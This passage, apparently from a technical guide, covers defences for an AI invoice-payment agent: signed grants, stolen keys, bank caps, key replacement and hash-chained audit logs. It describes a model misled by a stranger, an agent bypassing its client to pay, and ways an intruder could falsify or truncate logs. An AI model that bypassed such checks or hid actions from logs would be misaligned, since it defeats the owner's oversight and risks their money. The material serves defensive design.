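A grant forged with a stolen key is worse than a missing one. If a grant is missing, the client refuses the payment. If a payment bypasses the client, an accountant can see that no grant covers it. But a grant signed with the stolen key passes the checks at the client, the proxy and the bank, and so do any sub-grants made from it. An auditor looking a year later will find a validly signed grant that covers the payment.

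The signature cannot help the auditor, because it would be valid whether the owner or the thief had signed:

- P(valid signature | owner signed) = 1
- P(valid signature | thief signed) = 1

If the private key is stolen, a valid receipt on the log may even count against the key's owner. Nelson's draft calls such a receipt "non-repudiable evidence" that the holder of the private key authorised its contents. This is true, but the holder may be the thief, so a company that disputes the payment would have to prove the theft with other evidence.

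Under Nelson's rules, the owner signs grants and revocations with the same key, so the thief can also cancel the company's genuine grants, which stops work but doesn't let the thief steal anything.

Forgeries that exploit a flaw in one verifier are easier to expose, because correct software rejects them. Unpatched Java, for example, accepted a signature made of zeros. A company that stores its signed grants can therefore find these forgeries by repairing its verifier and checking every grant again. This doesn't work if an attacker has stolen the private key, or has broken the signature scheme and calculated the private key from the public key, because correct software accepts those signatures too.

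### Limits a thief cannot rewrite

Small limits and short validity periods work well against a misled model, because the model has to stay within a grant that the owner wrote. They don't restrict a thief who has the owner's key, because the thief can write a new grant with a higher limit and a later expiry date, so the company also needs limits that no grant can raise.

One such limit is a daily cap at the bank. Suppose the company has 60,000 euros in its account, the bank lets the agent's login pay out at most 1,000 euros a day, and the company notices a fraud after three days of payments. The table shows the worst loss.

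| What has gone wrong | Only the €2,000 grant limits spending | The bank also has a €1,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger misleads the model | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| The agent gets around the client | €60,000 | €3,000 |
| A thief has the owner's key | €60,000 | €3,000 |

The cap is useful only if the owner's key cannot change it. If the bank accepted a signed request to raise the cap, the thief would send one. The bank could instead require a branch visit or approval from a second person with a different key.

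The client can also have fixed limits of its own, such as refusing any grant that lasts longer than a week. This limit doesn't stop a thief who still has the key, because they can sign a new grant every week. On its own, it also doesn't stop someone who had the signing device for only a few minutes, because they could have signed a separate one-week grant for each week of the coming months. To make those advance grants useless, the bank could issue a new random number every Monday, and the client could accept only grants that contain the current number, which nobody could have known when signing earlier.

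A second check at the bank protects the company if its own client has a faulty verifier or an unchecked route. The two checks should use different software where possible, because in early 2022 two verifiers that relied on Java's faulty ECDSA code would have accepted the same forgery. The bank also needs its own copy of the pinned key. If it fetched the key from the client, it would accept whatever key an intruder had put there.

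Expiry dates also help against altered settings. OpenClaw's unsafe changes survived a restart because nothing in the configuration made them lapse. A permission with an end date eventually stops working even if nobody notices the problem.

### Replacing a lost or stolen key

Under Nelson's draft, an owner whose signing device goes missing should revoke every active receipt signed with the lost key, record the revocations in the log, and only then start using a new key. The owner should also notify every operator that holds one of the receipts.

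The owner cannot sign these revocations without the missing key. However, while they still have the key, they can sign a statement that cancels it and keep that statement in a safe. The draft has no format for such a statement, so the company's clients and bank would have to agree to accept it. Without the statement, the company has to delete the pinned key everywhere. Deleting it cancels every grant signed with the key, which is what the company wants after a theft.

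Nelson recommends replacing the key at least every 90 days, and whenever someone with access to it leaves or changes jobs. Routine replacement does not revoke the old key, so receipts signed with it stay valid until they expire. After a theft, the company therefore has to start signing with a new key and also tell its clients to stop accepting the old one.

The invoice company could proceed in this order:

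1. Ask the bank to block the agent's payments. This matters most, because some clients may take an hour to learn of a revocation.
2. Remove the old public key from every client, and ask the bank to remove its copy.
3. Create a new key on a clean device and install its public half through a channel the agent cannot use.
4. Find every grant signed with the old key and compare it with the owner's own list of what they signed.
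5. Write new grants for the work that still needs doing.
6. Replace any passwords and tokens the agent could reach, then let payments resume.

In step 4, the company should look back further than Thursday, when it noticed the loss, because someone may have used the key earlier. The owner's list is the best evidence, and the company should keep it somewhere other than the agent's computer. A grant with a valid signature that isn't on the list is probably the thief's. In step 5, the owner should write the terms from scratch, since copying them from old grants could renew one that the thief wrote.

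Step 6 is necessary because stopping an agent doesn't cancel its access to other services. According to VS Code's guide, resetting a user's saved approvals does not revoke any credentials, and closing a chat may leave background commands and scheduled jobs running. The guide also advises checking what has already happened outside the agent's own files. Issuing a new key does not recover money the agent has already paid on a false invoice.

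Some revocations can happen automatically, even if the owner hasn't noticed a problem. Under Nelson's draft, the software can connect to a company's sign-in system, which reports when a user's session ends or their password changes. The receipt linked to that user then stops working. But if the report doesn't identify a receipt, the software records the event and revokes nothing, so the company should test the connection before relying on it.

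A revocation can also arrive during an action. Under the draft, the client may finish reading a file but must abort anything that changes or destroys data. For a bank transfer this may be too late, because the client cannot recall a payment that the bank has already accepted.

### What a tamper-evident log reveals

After an incident the company needs records that an intruder could not have quietly rewritten. The hash-chained log described earlier can provide them. Each new hash also covers the previous one:

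- *h*₁ = Hash(entry 1)
- *h*ᵢ = Hash(entry *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose entry 5 in the log records a payment of 430 euros. If an intruder changes the amount to 340, the entry's hash, *h*₅, changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 6.

The intruder could repair the chain by recalculating every hash from entry 5 onward, which takes a computer well under a second, so the chain is useful only if someone else already has a later hash. If the company's accountant receives the latest hash every hour, the intruder cannot change anything recorded before the last message without producing a hash that differs from the accountant's. The log should be kept on a machine where the agent can add entries but cannot change anything else.

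The chain alone still can't reveal that someone has cut off the end of the log or shown different versions to different people. Nelson recommends sending the log's latest hash to an independently monitored public log. Including the number of entries makes a shortened log obvious, and the bank and the company can compare hashes to find out whether they were shown different versions.

The log should include refusals. Nelson requires an entry for every refused action, with its full context, the reason and the session's risk score, and considers refusals the main evidence for reconstructing an attack. A model under a stranger's influence often tries kinds of action it hasn't tried before. If the invoice agent normally has one refusal a week and suddenly has thirty, all for new payees, the owner should find out what the agent has been reading.

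But a thief with the owner's key causes no refusals, because every check passes. Watching for unfamiliar grants is more useful in that case. If clients accept only grants that are in the log, the thief has to record the false grant there, and the owner can get a phone alert for every new entry signed with their key. Nelson's draft forbids an agent to act until the log has confirmed receipt, but the full pseudocode never checks for confirmation. A client built from it would accept a grant that the thief had kept out of the log.

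A hash chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. An intruder who controls the client can record a payment of 430 euros but send 4,300, and the chain will preserve the false entry. If the agent bypasses the client, the log may contain no entry at all. The company can detect both by comparing the log with the bank's statement, because hiding either would require altering the bank's records too.
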